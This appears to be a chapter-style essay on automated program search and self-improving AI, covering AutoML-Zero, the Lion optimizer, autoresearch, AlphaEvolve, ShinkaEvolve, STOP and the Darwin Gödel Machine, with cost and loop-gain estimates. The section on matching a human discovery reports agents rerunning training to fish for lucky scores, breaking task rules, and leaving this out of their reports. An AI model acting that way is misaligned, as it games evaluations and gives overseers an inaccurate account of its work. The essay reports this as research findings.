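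Langdon then tried linear genetic programming, where a program is a list of instructions that store their results in a few shared registers. The task was to predict a chaotic sequence of numbers. *Open-Ended Evolution with Linear Genetic Programming* (Langdon, 2025) reported runs of up to 100,000 generations and programs of up to 4 million instructions. The runs typically found hundreds of improvements in the later stages. If "later" means the second half, that is still fewer than one improvement every 50 generations, and the count does not show whether the improvements were getting smaller.

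The linear programs lost less information at each step. Langdon (2026), in *Long Term Evolution Experiments with Linear Genetic Programming*, found that almost all their instructions moved information between registers without losing any. The programs were still typically robust to crossover and random mutation, so preserving information did not ensure that every change affected the output.

Langdon (2024) proposed keeping most of the code close to where the fitness function measures its effects, for example by using many small trees instead of one deep one. A change would then pass through only a few levels before it affected the score. An improver is hard to arrange this way, because a change to it affects the score only if it alters the programs the improver produces and those programs then perform differently on a test.

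## Searches for better learning algorithms

A better learning algorithm is the discovery a program search can make that is most likely to improve the improver, because many improvers now contain a trained neural network. If a search finds a cheaper way to train such networks, its owner can train a better improver for the same money. This happened on a small scale when AlphaEvolve, which uses Google's Gemini models, slightly sped up Gemini's training. Koza's filters and lenses, by contrast, did not improve the search that found them.

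A small search could improve itself rapidly in this way only if its discoveries worked on networks large enough to serve as improvers. Most of the searches below tested their candidates on much smaller networks.

### AutoML-Zero

In *AutoML-Zero* (2020), Real, Liang and colleagues at Google tried to evolve complete learning algorithms from school mathematics. Each candidate program had one function to prepare its memory, one to make predictions and one to learn from the correct answers. The instructions came from a list of 65 operations, such as adding two numbers, taking a sine or multiplying matrices. The team left out derivatives, which most neural networks need to learn, so evolution had to build any calculation that used them.

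The population started as empty programs. In each cycle, the computer deleted the oldest program, picked about ten others at random, copied the best and usually mutated the copy. A mutation could add or remove an instruction, change one of its inputs or outputs, or randomize a whole function. Fitness was accuracy on small tasks, such as telling two kinds of object apart in heavily compressed images.

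The team measured how rare useful programs were for linear regression, which fits a simple weighted sum to data. It made the task easier by fixing program length and allowing only the necessary operations, but still only about one random program in 10 million beat a standard method. With the same number of tests, evolution found five times as many. Its lead grew on harder tasks, and when the data no longer fitted a weighted sum, random search found none. These results count against Yampolskiy's comparison of evolution to random search.

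The best-known result came from tasks whose correct answers were the outputs of small neural networks. Programs scored on a single task stored that network's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. With 100 tasks, programs had to learn the weights each time, and evolution produced backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how each weight contributed to an error. But the team had again fixed the program lengths and supplied only operations that such networks use.

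In larger experiments with far fewer restrictions, evolution beat a simple hand-designed neural network in 13 of 20 runs. The best program scored 84.1 percent on the final image test, compared with 82.2 percent for the hand-designed network. The best program added noise to its inputs, standardized the size of its learning steps and combined weights from different stages of training. Researchers already knew all these techniques. The programs could not represent some other techniques that the best image-recognition systems relied on, such as convolution, which applies the same small filter across an image.

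Real and colleagues reported testing 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second on each processor core. At that speed, 10,000 cores running for five days would get through between 9 trillion and 43 trillion candidates, including duplicates that the software recognized and did not fully retest. Even at one cent per core-hour, such a run would cost $12,000, which is more than modest compute. The team also ran a simplified version of the search on fewer cores:

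| Processor cores | Runs | Share of runs that beat a plain neural network |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 100 | 0% |
| 100 | 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 30 | 53% |

*AutoML-Zero* cites EURISKO and Schmidhuber's thesis as early searches for programs that improve themselves, but Real and colleagues did not require self-improvement in their own search. People wrote the mutation procedure, and it stayed the same throughout. The evolved programs classified images, which did not help choose the next mutation.

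### The Lion optimizer

Several of the same researchers later searched for a better optimizer, the part of a learning algorithm that adjusts a network's weights, in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023). They filled their first population with copies of AdamW, the usual choice for training large networks. A random search of 2 million programs had found nothing nearly as good. Evolution found programs that scored clearly better on small test networks, even when the team spent four times as much computation on tuning AdamW's settings or random search.

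Each run generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs, but most were duplicates, and the computer had to test only about a tenth of the total. A run took 100 of Google's TPU v2 chips about three days. Scores usually stopped rising toward the end, and restarting from the best program produced further gains. With the repeats and restarts, the search used about 3,000 chip-days, which would cost less than $3,000 only if each chip rented for under about four cents an hour.

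Results on the small test networks did not reliably predict results on larger ones. Each test network took less than 20 minutes to train on a single chip, while the intended training jobs could be more than 10,000 times as large. When the researchers tried the evolving optimizers on a task about 500 times as large as the original, performance improved for a while and then got worse, even though scores on the small task kept rising. The decline began early in half of 50 runs. The researchers therefore tested promising programs on a series of larger tasks and at each stage kept only those that beat the existing optimizer.

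They then simplified the winner by hand, removing several functions that made no difference, and named the result Lion. Lion blends the latest gradient, which measures how a small change to each weight would affect the network's error, with an average of earlier gradients. It keeps only the sign of the result for each weight. It then moves every weight by the same amount in the direction that should reduce the error, apart from a standard correction that keeps weights small.

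In some image-recognition tests, Lion matched AdamW with a fifth of the training computation. It also trained language models with up to 731 million weights as much as twice as fast. But most of the benefit for language models disappeared at larger scale, where it would have been most valuable. Chen and colleagues found that models with 1.1 billion to 7.5 billion weights, trained on much more text, predicted text no better with Lion than with another standard optimizer, although Lion's models did slightly better on other language tests.

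Later reviews have been favorable but cautious. *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) credits Lion with using less memory than optimizers in the Adam family and matching or beating them on several large tasks. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) notes that Lion is easy to read and analyze, but warns that optimizers discovered on small models need careful testing on larger ones. Lion has not become the default choice. One well-known training program from 2026, described below, uses AdamW together with Muon, a human-designed optimizer.

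A newer system, *OPTScientist* (2026), has AI agents write optimizers in a restricted programming language. The language is meant to produce fewer errors than unrestricted code while allowing more variety than earlier systems that could only vary known methods. Lenat faced a similar choice when he broke EURISKO's heuristics into short pieces of known types.

### Overnight loops on one GPU

In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a search small enough to run overnight on one GPU. Instead of random mutation, it uses a language model agent to change the code. The system has three main files. The first prepares the data and measures the results, and the agent may not change it. The second contains about 630 lines of code that train a small language model, and the agent may edit anything in it. The third contains a person's instructions to the agent.

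The agent edits the training code, runs it for five minutes and checks a single score, which measures how well the small model predicts new text. If the score improves, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise it restores the old code and tries something else. It runs about twelve experiments an hour. This is an evolutionary program search that keeps only one program at a time.

A progress chart that Garry's List reproduced shows that the agent kept 15 of 83 experiments, or 18 percent. Adlrocha's *Auto-research* reports that the agent improved the score by 2.82 percent in a 10.5-hour session on an H100, a powerful GPU. It found a missing safeguard against overfitting that the code's maintainers had overlooked for months. Mentat's *autoresearch* describes a run of about two days in which the agent made hundreds of edits and kept about twenty. The improvements from these early experiments cut the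 time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by 11 percent, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

The gains probably shrank during the runs. The first change on the chart halved the batch, the amount of text the model processes before each adjustment to its weights, so that more adjustments fitted into five minutes. The same change gave the largest single gain in the 10.5-hour session. Most later changes on the chart were finer. For example, the agent shortened the stretch of text that some layers examine to a quarter of the maximum, and then to an eighth.

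The success rate may have fallen too. At twelve experiments an hour, a two-day run has time for 576, so twenty successes would be about 3.5 percent, compared with 18 percent on the chart. This comparison is rough, because the runs may have used different settings and the number of edits in the longer one is unclear.

Karpathy's loop never changed the language model that proposed the edits, so a decline would mean good changes were becoming harder to find. To complete the loop, someone would have to use the discoveries to train a better agent. If the 11 percent saving carried over to the agent's own training, a developer could train the next agent for about 12 percent longer at the same cost. For a loop gain of one, that extra training would have to make the agent good enough to find another 11 percent saving in the same research time, even though the easiest savings were gone.

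Some critics told Fortune (2026) that Karpathy had mostly rediscovered AutoML, the automated design of machine-learning systems, which large companies had used for years. The cycle of editing, testing and selecting is old. The important difference is the language model, which can use what people already know about training networks to choose its edits. Autoresearch's success rate was 18 percent, against one in 10 million for AutoML-Zero's random programs, but the comparison favors autoresearch because it started from good code and counted any improvement as a success.

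Others soon used similar loops. The programmer Simon Willison described a project in which Claude, Anthropic's AI model, ran 90 experiments to make a large language model run efficiently from a computer's flash storage. Efficiency gains like these could directly help an improver by letting it try more ideas with the same computing resources.

Further gains can require much more computation. In a much larger effort by Prime Intellect, an AI company, agents tried to reach a set score in as few training steps as possible. They made about 10,000 runs and used about 14,000 GPU-hours, nearly 300 times as much as a two-day run on one GPU. The best result was 2,930 steps, 2 percent fewer than the human record of 2,990. No doubt the improvement was small partly because people had already worked hard to reduce the number of steps. Prime Intellect found the agents very good at adjusting settings and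 combining methods.

### From small models to large ones

Small experiments reveal only part of what makes large models better. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that better algorithms increased training efficiency about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. To find the sources of this gain, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small models with and without many of the main innovations in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Together, the changes they tested increased efficiency less than 10-fold.

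Most of the remaining progress that Gundlach and colleagues could explain came from two changes that helped more as models grew. The first was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to transformers, the design behind today's language models. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. They extended the trend to a typical large training run in 2023 and estimated that an early transformer would be 352 times as efficient as an LSTM.

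The second change, a better rule for dividing a growing budget between larger models and more training text, added another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes accounted for 88 percent of the gains in the reconstruction.

Smaller innovations, such as new activation functions, helped about as much at every size the team tested, and so did switching from SGD, an older optimizer, to Adam. This suggests that a search on one GPU can find modest improvements that still help at larger sizes. *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained* reports that improvements found on models with 12 layers also worked on models with 24. Some of autoresearch's other discoveries may not carry over as well, because the agent optimizes for five-minute runs on a particular chip. Halving the batch size, for instance, may help much less in a longer run.

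Agents can also find training methods that work on somewhat larger models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for ways to reduce faults such as deception. The agents trained models for about 30 minutes at a time on one GPU. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. These methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. But these faults had public benchmarks, so the agents always had a clear target.

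Several small discoveries may also help less together than their separate benefits suggest. Gundlach and colleagues tested a set of changes whose separate benefits multiplied to a factor of 21.7, but all the changes together gave an improvement of only 7.9 times. A search that keeps finding useful changes can therefore still slow down, because their benefits partly overlap.

Small searches are most likely to miss the most important discoveries. The transformer's advantage looked ordinary on small models, and Gundlach and colleagues suggested that some algorithms might do worse than the alternatives at small sizes but better at large ones. Autoresearch would reject such an algorithm after five minutes. A person could tell the agent to save promising failures for a larger test, but someone would have to pay for it.

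The estimate of 352 is uncertain because it extrapolates from models with fewer than 30 million weights to a training run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, so a small error in the slope would change it greatly. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had found little sign of algorithms whose advantage grew with scale, but it relied on statistical models of many published systems, while Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers and LSTMs directly. Their experiments give better evidence about whether the advantage grows than about how large it becomes.

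*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives two simple formulas for a system's capability C, based on the quality of its algorithms A and its training computation T. In the usual one, C = A × T, so doubling A doubles C on any computer. In an extreme alternative, C = min(A, T) × T, better algorithms help only while there is enough computation to use them. If A is 100 and T is 10, C is 100. Doubling A changes nothing, but doubling T raises C to 400. Under this formula, a self-improving program on fixed hardware would stop gaining capability once A reached T.

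The same paper offers another explanation for the historical pattern. Researchers may have found algorithms that favor large models because their budgets were growing and they were looking for ways to spend them. If so, a search confined to small computers might find improvements that people had less reason to look for, and the past would be a poor guide to how well such a search would do.

### Matching a human discovery

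The single-GPU loops mainly adjusted and combined known techniques. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether AI agents could invent a new one. The research group Epoch AI asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to match a recent human discovery that they had never seen. They had to develop a new method that improved on a strong existing one for the later stage of training, after a language model has learned to predict text. Each had no internet access and 3,000 GPU-hours, which cost thousands of dollars, near the top of the range for modest compute.

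The comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. After adjusting for time and excluding gains from breaking the task's rules, Epoch put the figure at 15 percent. Even that gain apparently came from methods Sol had already learned. In the full report, Owen (2026) puts Fable 5 at 2 percent, which the summary does not count as a real improvement.

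Both agents had also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced better scores. Fable 5 wrote that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned the repeats only briefly in its report, and Sol left them out of its own. EURISKO's heuristic H59 had also raised its own score without doing useful work. Any search that keeps the highest score will collect some lucky results, so researchers need to retest its discoveries on new data before building on them.

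The agents lacked ideas, but they also had trouble turning a known idea into a working training method. Epoch tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the SDPO paper during training. Astra scored highest, with a method based on a partial reconstruction of SDPO, but neither model matched the original result. Fable 5 also fell short when the researchers gave it the text of the paper.

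Other tests of open-ended research had similar results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents worked on the main questions of unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars of computation. The agents completed all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. In November 2026, Radar Digital's *FrontierML* reported that five models fell below the target on a benchmark of 25 machine-learning research problems. The agents had 12 hours and access to H100s, and had to design their own experiments and measures of success, which is much harder than improving a score that someone else has chosen.

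These results could soon be out of date. Owen and Bye judged that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have, and Epoch plans to repeat the test. The test has used only one human discovery so far, and a different one might have been easier or harder to match.

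## AlphaEvolve and other searches guided by language models

Karpathy's autoresearch keeps one program and has an agent edit it. Other searches give a language model a population of programs to build on. The best known is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025.

### What a language model adds

Most random edits break a program or achieve nothing, but a language model has learned from vast amounts of human code what working programs look like. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, 2026) took 36 prompts that had each produced a search's best program so far and gave each one to a model ten more times. For a typical prompt, all ten new programs ran and gave valid answers.

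That sample is favorable because every prompt had already worked once. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) had a model write programs for machine-learning competitions, and almost none ran without errors on the first attempt. The task descriptions left out small details of the data, so the researchers had to let the model debug its programs.

AlphaEvolve's forerunner was FunSearch, also from Google DeepMind. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) used it on the cap set problem, which asks how many points can be chosen from a grid with three positions in each dimension so that no three lie in a line. They wrote a program that added points one at a time, always taking the allowed point with the highest priority. FunSearch evolved only the function that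 set the priorities, starting from one that gave every point the same priority. Each prompt contained two earlier functions, the worse one first, and the header of a third for the language model to complete.

FunSearch found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any previously known. It needed about a million samples from the model, and only four of 140 runs found the set. Romera-Paredes and colleagues described the model as a source of varied, working programs "with occasionally interesting ideas". They also found that the choice of model made little difference, provided it was trained on enough code. A search like that gains little from a better language model, so making the model more efficient to train would barely improve the search.

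AlphaEvolve benefits from better models. According to *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), the system also needs only thousands of samples, where FunSearch used millions, and can evolve hundreds of lines of code instead of 10 to 20.

### One cycle of AlphaEvolve

Before a run, a person supplies a working program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change and writes the fitness function. The starting program can be very crude. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps, which Novikov and colleagues illustrate with a program that trains an image classifier:

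1. The program database supplies a parent program and a few others as inspiration. It favors high scores but also keeps different kinds of program in circulation.
2. AlphaEvolve writes a prompt containing these programs, their scores, instructions and any background the user has provided, such as a research paper. In the example, the parent classifies 86.2 percent of images correctly and an earlier program 79.6 percent.
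3. A language model proposes an edit, giving the exact code to remove and the code to put in its place. Here it makes the network deeper and replaces the Adam optimizer with AdamW. The 2025 system used Gemini 2.0 Flash for many quick suggestions and Gemini 2.0 Pro for fewer, better ones.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the edit, runs the new program and scores it. It can start with easy tests so that bad candidates fail cheaply. The new program then enters the database with its score.

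Edits can build on one another over many cycles. AlphaEvolve's best-known result came from evolving a program that searches for faster ways to multiply matrices. Fifteen successive mutations changed the program's optimizer, starting values and measure of error, among other things. The evolved program found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method derived from Volker Strassen's 1969 work requires. On more than 50 other mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in about 75 percent of cases and beat it in about 20 percent.

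The language model stays the same throughout a run, but its instructions can change. The model suggests new wording for its prompts, and AlphaEvolve evolves these suggestions in a separate database. The search can therefore change part of the improver.

AlphaEvolve can use far more than a modest amount of compute. Novikov and colleagues considered it practical to use around 100 compute-hours to test a single candidate, so a run with thousands of candidates could take hundreds of thousands of compute-hours.

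### How much AlphaEvolve speeds up its own improvement

Gemini's training uses a kernel (a small low-level program) that multiplies large matrices in pieces. AlphaEvolve found a better rule for choosing the size of the pieces. The new rule made the kernel 23 percent faster on average than the rule Google's experts had written, and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent. AlphaEvolve also found a short formula for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centers. The formula recovers an average of 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources, which would otherwise sit idle.

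Two other results concern the hardware and software that run AI models. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in Google's TPU chips, although other design software independently found the same simplification. It also made a kernel that computes attention 32 percent faster in a transformer model that Google runs at scale.

A large gain in one component can be a small gain overall. If making a kernel 23 percent faster saves 1 percent of training time, the kernel probably took up only about 5 percent of that time, so even a kernel that ran instantly could save no more than about 5 percent.

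A 1 percent cut in training time allows about 1.01 percent more training with the same computing capacity. Suppose, generously, that all the capacity recovered in the data centers also went toward training the next Gemini. Google could then do about 1.7 percent more training (1.0101 × 1.007 ≈ 1.017). If the next round of research sped up in proportion, work that had taken 100 days would take a little over 98.

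The loop gain would be one only if that extra 1.7 percent led to another 1.7 percent with the same resources. Even then, the amount of training Google could do would take about 41 rounds to double. Novikov and colleagues called the gains "moderate" and said that the feedback loops took months. At three months per round, doubling would take about ten years.

This calculation leaves out two possible benefits. First, AlphaEvolve may save engineers' time. Novikov and colleagues wrote that it had cut the work of optimizing a kernel from several months to days, though Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), said the work had previously taken weeks. Where this work was delaying a new model, the next round could start much sooner. Second, Google could train Gemini on AlphaEvolve's discoveries. Novikov and colleagues called this a natural next step that would probably improve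 AlphaEvolve too, and it might well matter more than 1.7 percent of extra training.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the system had become a regular tool for designing TPUs. One of its circuit designs, which the company called counterintuitive, went into the next generation of chips. In two days, AlphaEvolve also found better rules for deciding what to keep in a computer's fast memory, a task that had taken people months. Klarna, a payments company, used it to double the training speed of one of its largest transformer models.

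Klarna's gain is far larger than the 1 percent for Gemini, probably because Google's engineers had already heavily optimized Gemini's training. The 2026 update gives no figure for any further fall in Gemini's training time, so there is no second gain to compare with the first. AlphaEvolve has clearly become more useful to Google, but these results do not show whether its loop gain is rising.

### Circle packing for $12

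Cheaper versions of AlphaEvolve soon appeared, and circle packing became their usual test. A program has to fit 26 non-overlapping circles of any size into a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The best known sum was 2.634 until AlphaEvolve reached 2.63586.

ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system from the Japanese company Sakana AI (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025), beat AlphaEvolve's result after testing only 150 programs. Gideoni and colleagues put the cost of the run at about $12. ShinkaEvolve reduces the number of tests by favoring parents that score well but have few offspring, and by rejecting near-copies before running them. It also tracks which of several language models produces the largest improvements during the run, and uses that model more often.

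ShinkaEvolve has also improved a method for training language models that divide their work among many small "experts". It tested 30 ideas for keeping all the experts in use, on a model with 556 million weights. The best idea also worked on a model with 2.7 billion weights, where it consistently did slightly better than an established method.

OpenEvolve, another open-source system, began as an attempt to reproduce AlphaEvolve (Sharma, 2025). Its project page advertises state-of-the-art circle packing, but it reached only 2.541 when Gideoni and colleagues ran it for 300 rounds, and it failed to complete three of their nine problems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes a third open system, which matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.

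These searches easily meet the definition of modest compute if we count only the money spent on the search itself, but they depend on language models that took far more computation to train.

### Asking the same question many times

Gideoni and colleagues suspected that much of the complexity in these systems was unnecessary. They compared ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods. Repeated sampling asks a language model to solve the problem from scratch many times and keeps the best answer. Sequential sampling starts by generating 20 programs. Each time the model then writes a new program, it is shown three of them, chosen at random from those that ran. After ten such rounds, the method starts again. It doesn't favor programs with higher scores, so it lacks the selection step of an ordinary evolutionary search.

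The researchers gave each method $20 per problem and the same brief instructions. On nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six and repeated sampling on four. In circle packing, the differences among the best three methods were tiny:

| Method | Language model | Budget | Sum of radii |
|---|---|---|---:|
| AlphaEvolve | Gemini 2.0 | unknown | 2.63586 |
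| ShinkaEvolve | Gemini 2.5 | $20 | 2.63598 |
| Sequential sampling | Gemini 2.5 Pro | $20 | 2.63590 |
| Repeated sampling | Gemini 2.5 Pro | $20 | 2.632 |
| OpenEvolve | GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini | 300 rounds | 2.541 |

Sequential sampling also matched or beat AlphaEvolve on four of the nine problems. The newer Gemini model may partly explain this, since Novikov and colleagues had used Gemini 2.0. The comparison with ShinkaEvolve is fairer, although the high cost limited the researchers to one ShinkaEvolve run per problem.

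AlphaEvolve's largest lead was on the problem of how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions. It found an arrangement of 593, one more than the previous record. ShinkaEvolve reached 402, and the two simple methods each reached 438. Gideoni and colleagues noted that AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance. They also noted that language models tend to build an arrangement from scratch instead of extending a known one, so a long series of small improvements probably helps on problems like this.

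ShinkaEvolve's developers knew about the comparison. Risi works at Sakana AI, and Lange helped with the ShinkaEvolve runs and discussed the work throughout. The criticism came from another paper, *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026), which argues that the simple methods do not consistently beat both AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve in any of the areas tested. It also reports that they did worse in three areas that it tested itself. But it proposes another simple method instead, so it gives little support to the more elaborate systems.

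### The formulation and the hints

The formulation of a problem often mattered more than the search method. In one of the nine problems, the goal is to find a function that makes a certain mathematical bound as low as possible. With the standard formulation, AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods all lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then reformulated the problem so that the programs could search a larger family of functions without numerical errors. With the new formulation, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large as the earlier one.

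Circle packing can also be made easier. In a version described in *ExpEvolve* (2026), the program chooses only the centers of the circles, and a standard method calculates the best radii for those centers. The search then has to find 52 numbers instead of 78.

Hints can have a similar effect. ShinkaEvolve's usual prompt for circle packing gives the best known sum, recommends circles of different sizes, discusses where to put them and names suitable optimization software. ShinkaEvolve reached its best result in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a prompt containing little expert knowledge. Both simple methods, however, scored lower with ShinkaEvolve's prompt than without it. Gideoni and colleagues suspected that ShinkaEvolve's developers had written the prompt to correct mistakes they had seen the system make.

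AlphaEvolve's developers also had help of this kind from the mathematicians Terence Tao and Javier Gómez-Serrano, who suggested most of the open problems the system made progress on and advised on how to formulate them. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a later project that used AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. The paper reports, as Gideoni and colleagues note, that a good formulation, or telling AlphaEvolve about a relevant theorem, could decide whether the search succeeded or got stuck.

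Setting up a problem can take much longer than running the search. Google DeepMind said it prepared most of its mathematical experiments within hours, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, found that experts worked for many months to discover which constraints and rewards led to valid solutions. Lange and colleagues said that ShinkaEvolve was limited by its need for human experts to specify each task. To improve itself without help, a search would also have to do this work, which people do for these systems.

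### Removing the archive or the strong model

The developers' tests seem to contradict the success of simple sampling. In one test, Novikov and colleagues removed only AlphaEvolve's evolving population and gave the model the same starting program every time. Results were clearly worse on both matrix multiplication and the sphere problem. Lange and colleagues found the same with ShinkaEvolve. Always editing the starting program worked worst, and always editing the current best program worked well at first but soon stopped improving results.

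Both findings could be right. A model that must keep editing one crude program may stay close to that program's design, while Gideoni's repeated sampling lets the model choose a new design every time. The developers showed that their systems need an archive of earlier programs, but not that an archive beats a well-designed search without one.

The choice of language model matters more for these systems than it did for FunSearch. AlphaEvolve did worse on matrix multiplication when it used only a small model, and ShinkaEvolve did worse on circle packing with GPT-5-nano alone than with a mixture of models. In *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* (2026), ShinkaEvolve used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and its best circle packing reached only about 2.26. That is about 14 percent below ShinkaEvolve's result with stronger models, though the set-up also differed in other ways.

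Another of Novikov's tests resembles a frozen-improver test, because it compared AlphaEvolve with and without the ability to evolve its own prompts, which are part of the improver. With the same computing budget, AlphaEvolve did better when it could evolve them. The test covered only one task, matrix multiplication.

### How far the gains build on one another

Pelleriti and colleagues examined 121 runs of four systems, including ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve. Each run lasted 100 rounds, but the best program was typically only about six edits away from the starting program in mathematics and four in programming contests. Most of the other edits led to no improvement. AlphaEvolve's 15 successive mutations show that longer chains of edits are possible.

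The searches also repeated themselves. About 30 percent of the lines they added were identical to lines they had deleted earlier from an ancestor of the same program, and this share grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs. This happened in all four systems, even EvoX, which changes its own search strategy during a run.

The most common type of edit adjusted a program's numerical settings, but larger changes to its design were more likely to raise the score. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and tuned their settings with a standard method, using only 24 tests per program. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best program from the whole run. Much of the later search apparently produced gains that ordinary tuning could have found with fewer tests.

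High scores can also be misleading. Pelleriti and colleagues scored the best programs for programming contest problems again, using hidden tests. For two of the four systems, at least 30 percent of the problems showed signs of overfitting, meaning that the programs had adapted to the visible tests in ways that did not carry over to the hidden ones.

This problem becomes more serious when people use a search to improve part of an AI system. Lange and colleagues used ShinkaEvolve to design scaffolds, the code that prompts a language model and combines its answers. The best scaffold it found for competition mathematics asked three "experts" for solutions, had each solution reviewed and then asked an "editor" for a final answer. Lange and colleagues reported that this scaffold beat simpler methods, including a majority vote among several answers from the same model.

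Gideoni and colleagues found that the scores were too noisy to support that conclusion. ShinkaEvolve had tested each scaffold three times on 30 questions, so it could easily choose one that had been lucky. On a newer set of questions, the automatically designed scaffolds all did worse than a majority vote. After ten tests of each, there was no clear difference between ShinkaEvolve's scaffold and one from repeated sampling. When the researchers retested the most promising scaffolds more thoroughly before choosing one, repeated sampling found a scaffold that did about as well as a majority vote among ten answers.

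## The Darwin Gödel Machine and other self-editing agents

A coding agent is a language model plus a scaffold that gives the model tools, instructions and a working routine. Because the scaffold is ordinary code, the agent can edit it, and an edit that makes the agent a better programmer may also help it make the next edit. The scaffolds that ShinkaEvolve designed, by contrast, answered mathematics questions and played no part in the search that produced them.

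### From proof to testing

The idea comes from Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which changes its code only after proving that the change is useful. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who wrote self-referential formulas in 1931. In *Gödel Machines*, the original report, the program starts with axioms about its hardware, its own code and a utility function that defines its goal. Its proof searcher then tries ways of generating proofs until one succeeds. In *2006* (2007), a history of AI, Schmidhuber added that a proven rewrite could destroy the proof searcher itself.

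Coding agents cannot meet this standard. If an agent gives itself a tool for running tests, the effect depends on how its language model reacts to the tool, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, point out that a tool designed for one set-up may confuse the agent in another. Their system and its relatives therefore make the change and then test the new agent. Testing is practical, but it gives up Schmidhuber's guarantee, because a bad change can score well by luck and a change that lowers the score now may lead to a better agent later.

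### The Self-Taught Optimizer

An early version of this approach was the Self-Taught Optimizer, or STOP. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, started with a short program that asks a language model for better solutions to a task and returns the one with the highest score. They scored this improver by the average score of the solutions it produced. Raising that average is itself a task, so the improver could work on its own code:

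I(t) = I(t − 1) applied to I(t − 1)

The main test used ten-bit strings. A hidden rule labeled each string by whether certain bits contained an odd number of ones, and some of the labels were wrong. The improver had to produce a program that predicted the labels of new strings.

With GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, average results improved over one to three rounds of self-improvement. With the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, they got worse. Only 3 of 25 runs with GPT-3.5 improved results by at least 3 percent, although it had started with a higher score than GPT-4 (65 percent against 61). GPT-3.5's ideas were often reasonable, but its code was too simple or wrong. Some edits did little harm to a short solution but damaged the longer improver, which then had to make the next edit. A self-improvement loop can therefore compound damage as well as gains, and which of these happened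 depended largely on the quality of the model.

One improver GPT-4 produced also beat the original on five other tasks. On a logic problem called 3-SAT, the score rose from 21.2 to 75.1 percent, but on an assignment problem it rose only from 20.6 to 22.1. Many of the new improvers used standard search methods, such as keeping several of the best solutions and building on each. Some used genetic algorithms, so GPT-4 was in effect writing its own evolutionary program searches.

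### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) begins with one simple coding agent that can run commands and edit files. In each round, DGM picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. A second language model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement, which the parent makes to a copy of its own code. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

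Better agents are more likely to become parents, but so are agents with few offspring. The chance of selection is proportional to

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where α is the share of tasks the agent solves and n is the number of its working offspring. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no offspring gets a weight of 0.5. With four offspring, its weight falls to 0.1. An agent that solves a fifth of the tasks and has no offspring gets about 0.05, so the search still returns to it occasionally.

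Zhang and colleagues tested their agents on two benchmarks. SWE-bench contains real problems from Python software projects, and the agent has to find and edit the right files. Polyglot contains smaller exercises in six programming languages. To save money, the researchers tried each new agent on ten tasks and gave it more only if it did well enough.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20 percent. The score on the Polyglot tasks used in the search rose from 14 to 38 percent. The agents had learned to edit a few lines at a time instead of replacing whole files, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best one. One version also rejected any solution of its own that changed only the test files, and tried again.

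The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, mostly for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is more than a modest compute budget. Polyglot was far cheaper. Testing an agent on 60 tasks cost about $5, compared with $350 on SWE-bench.

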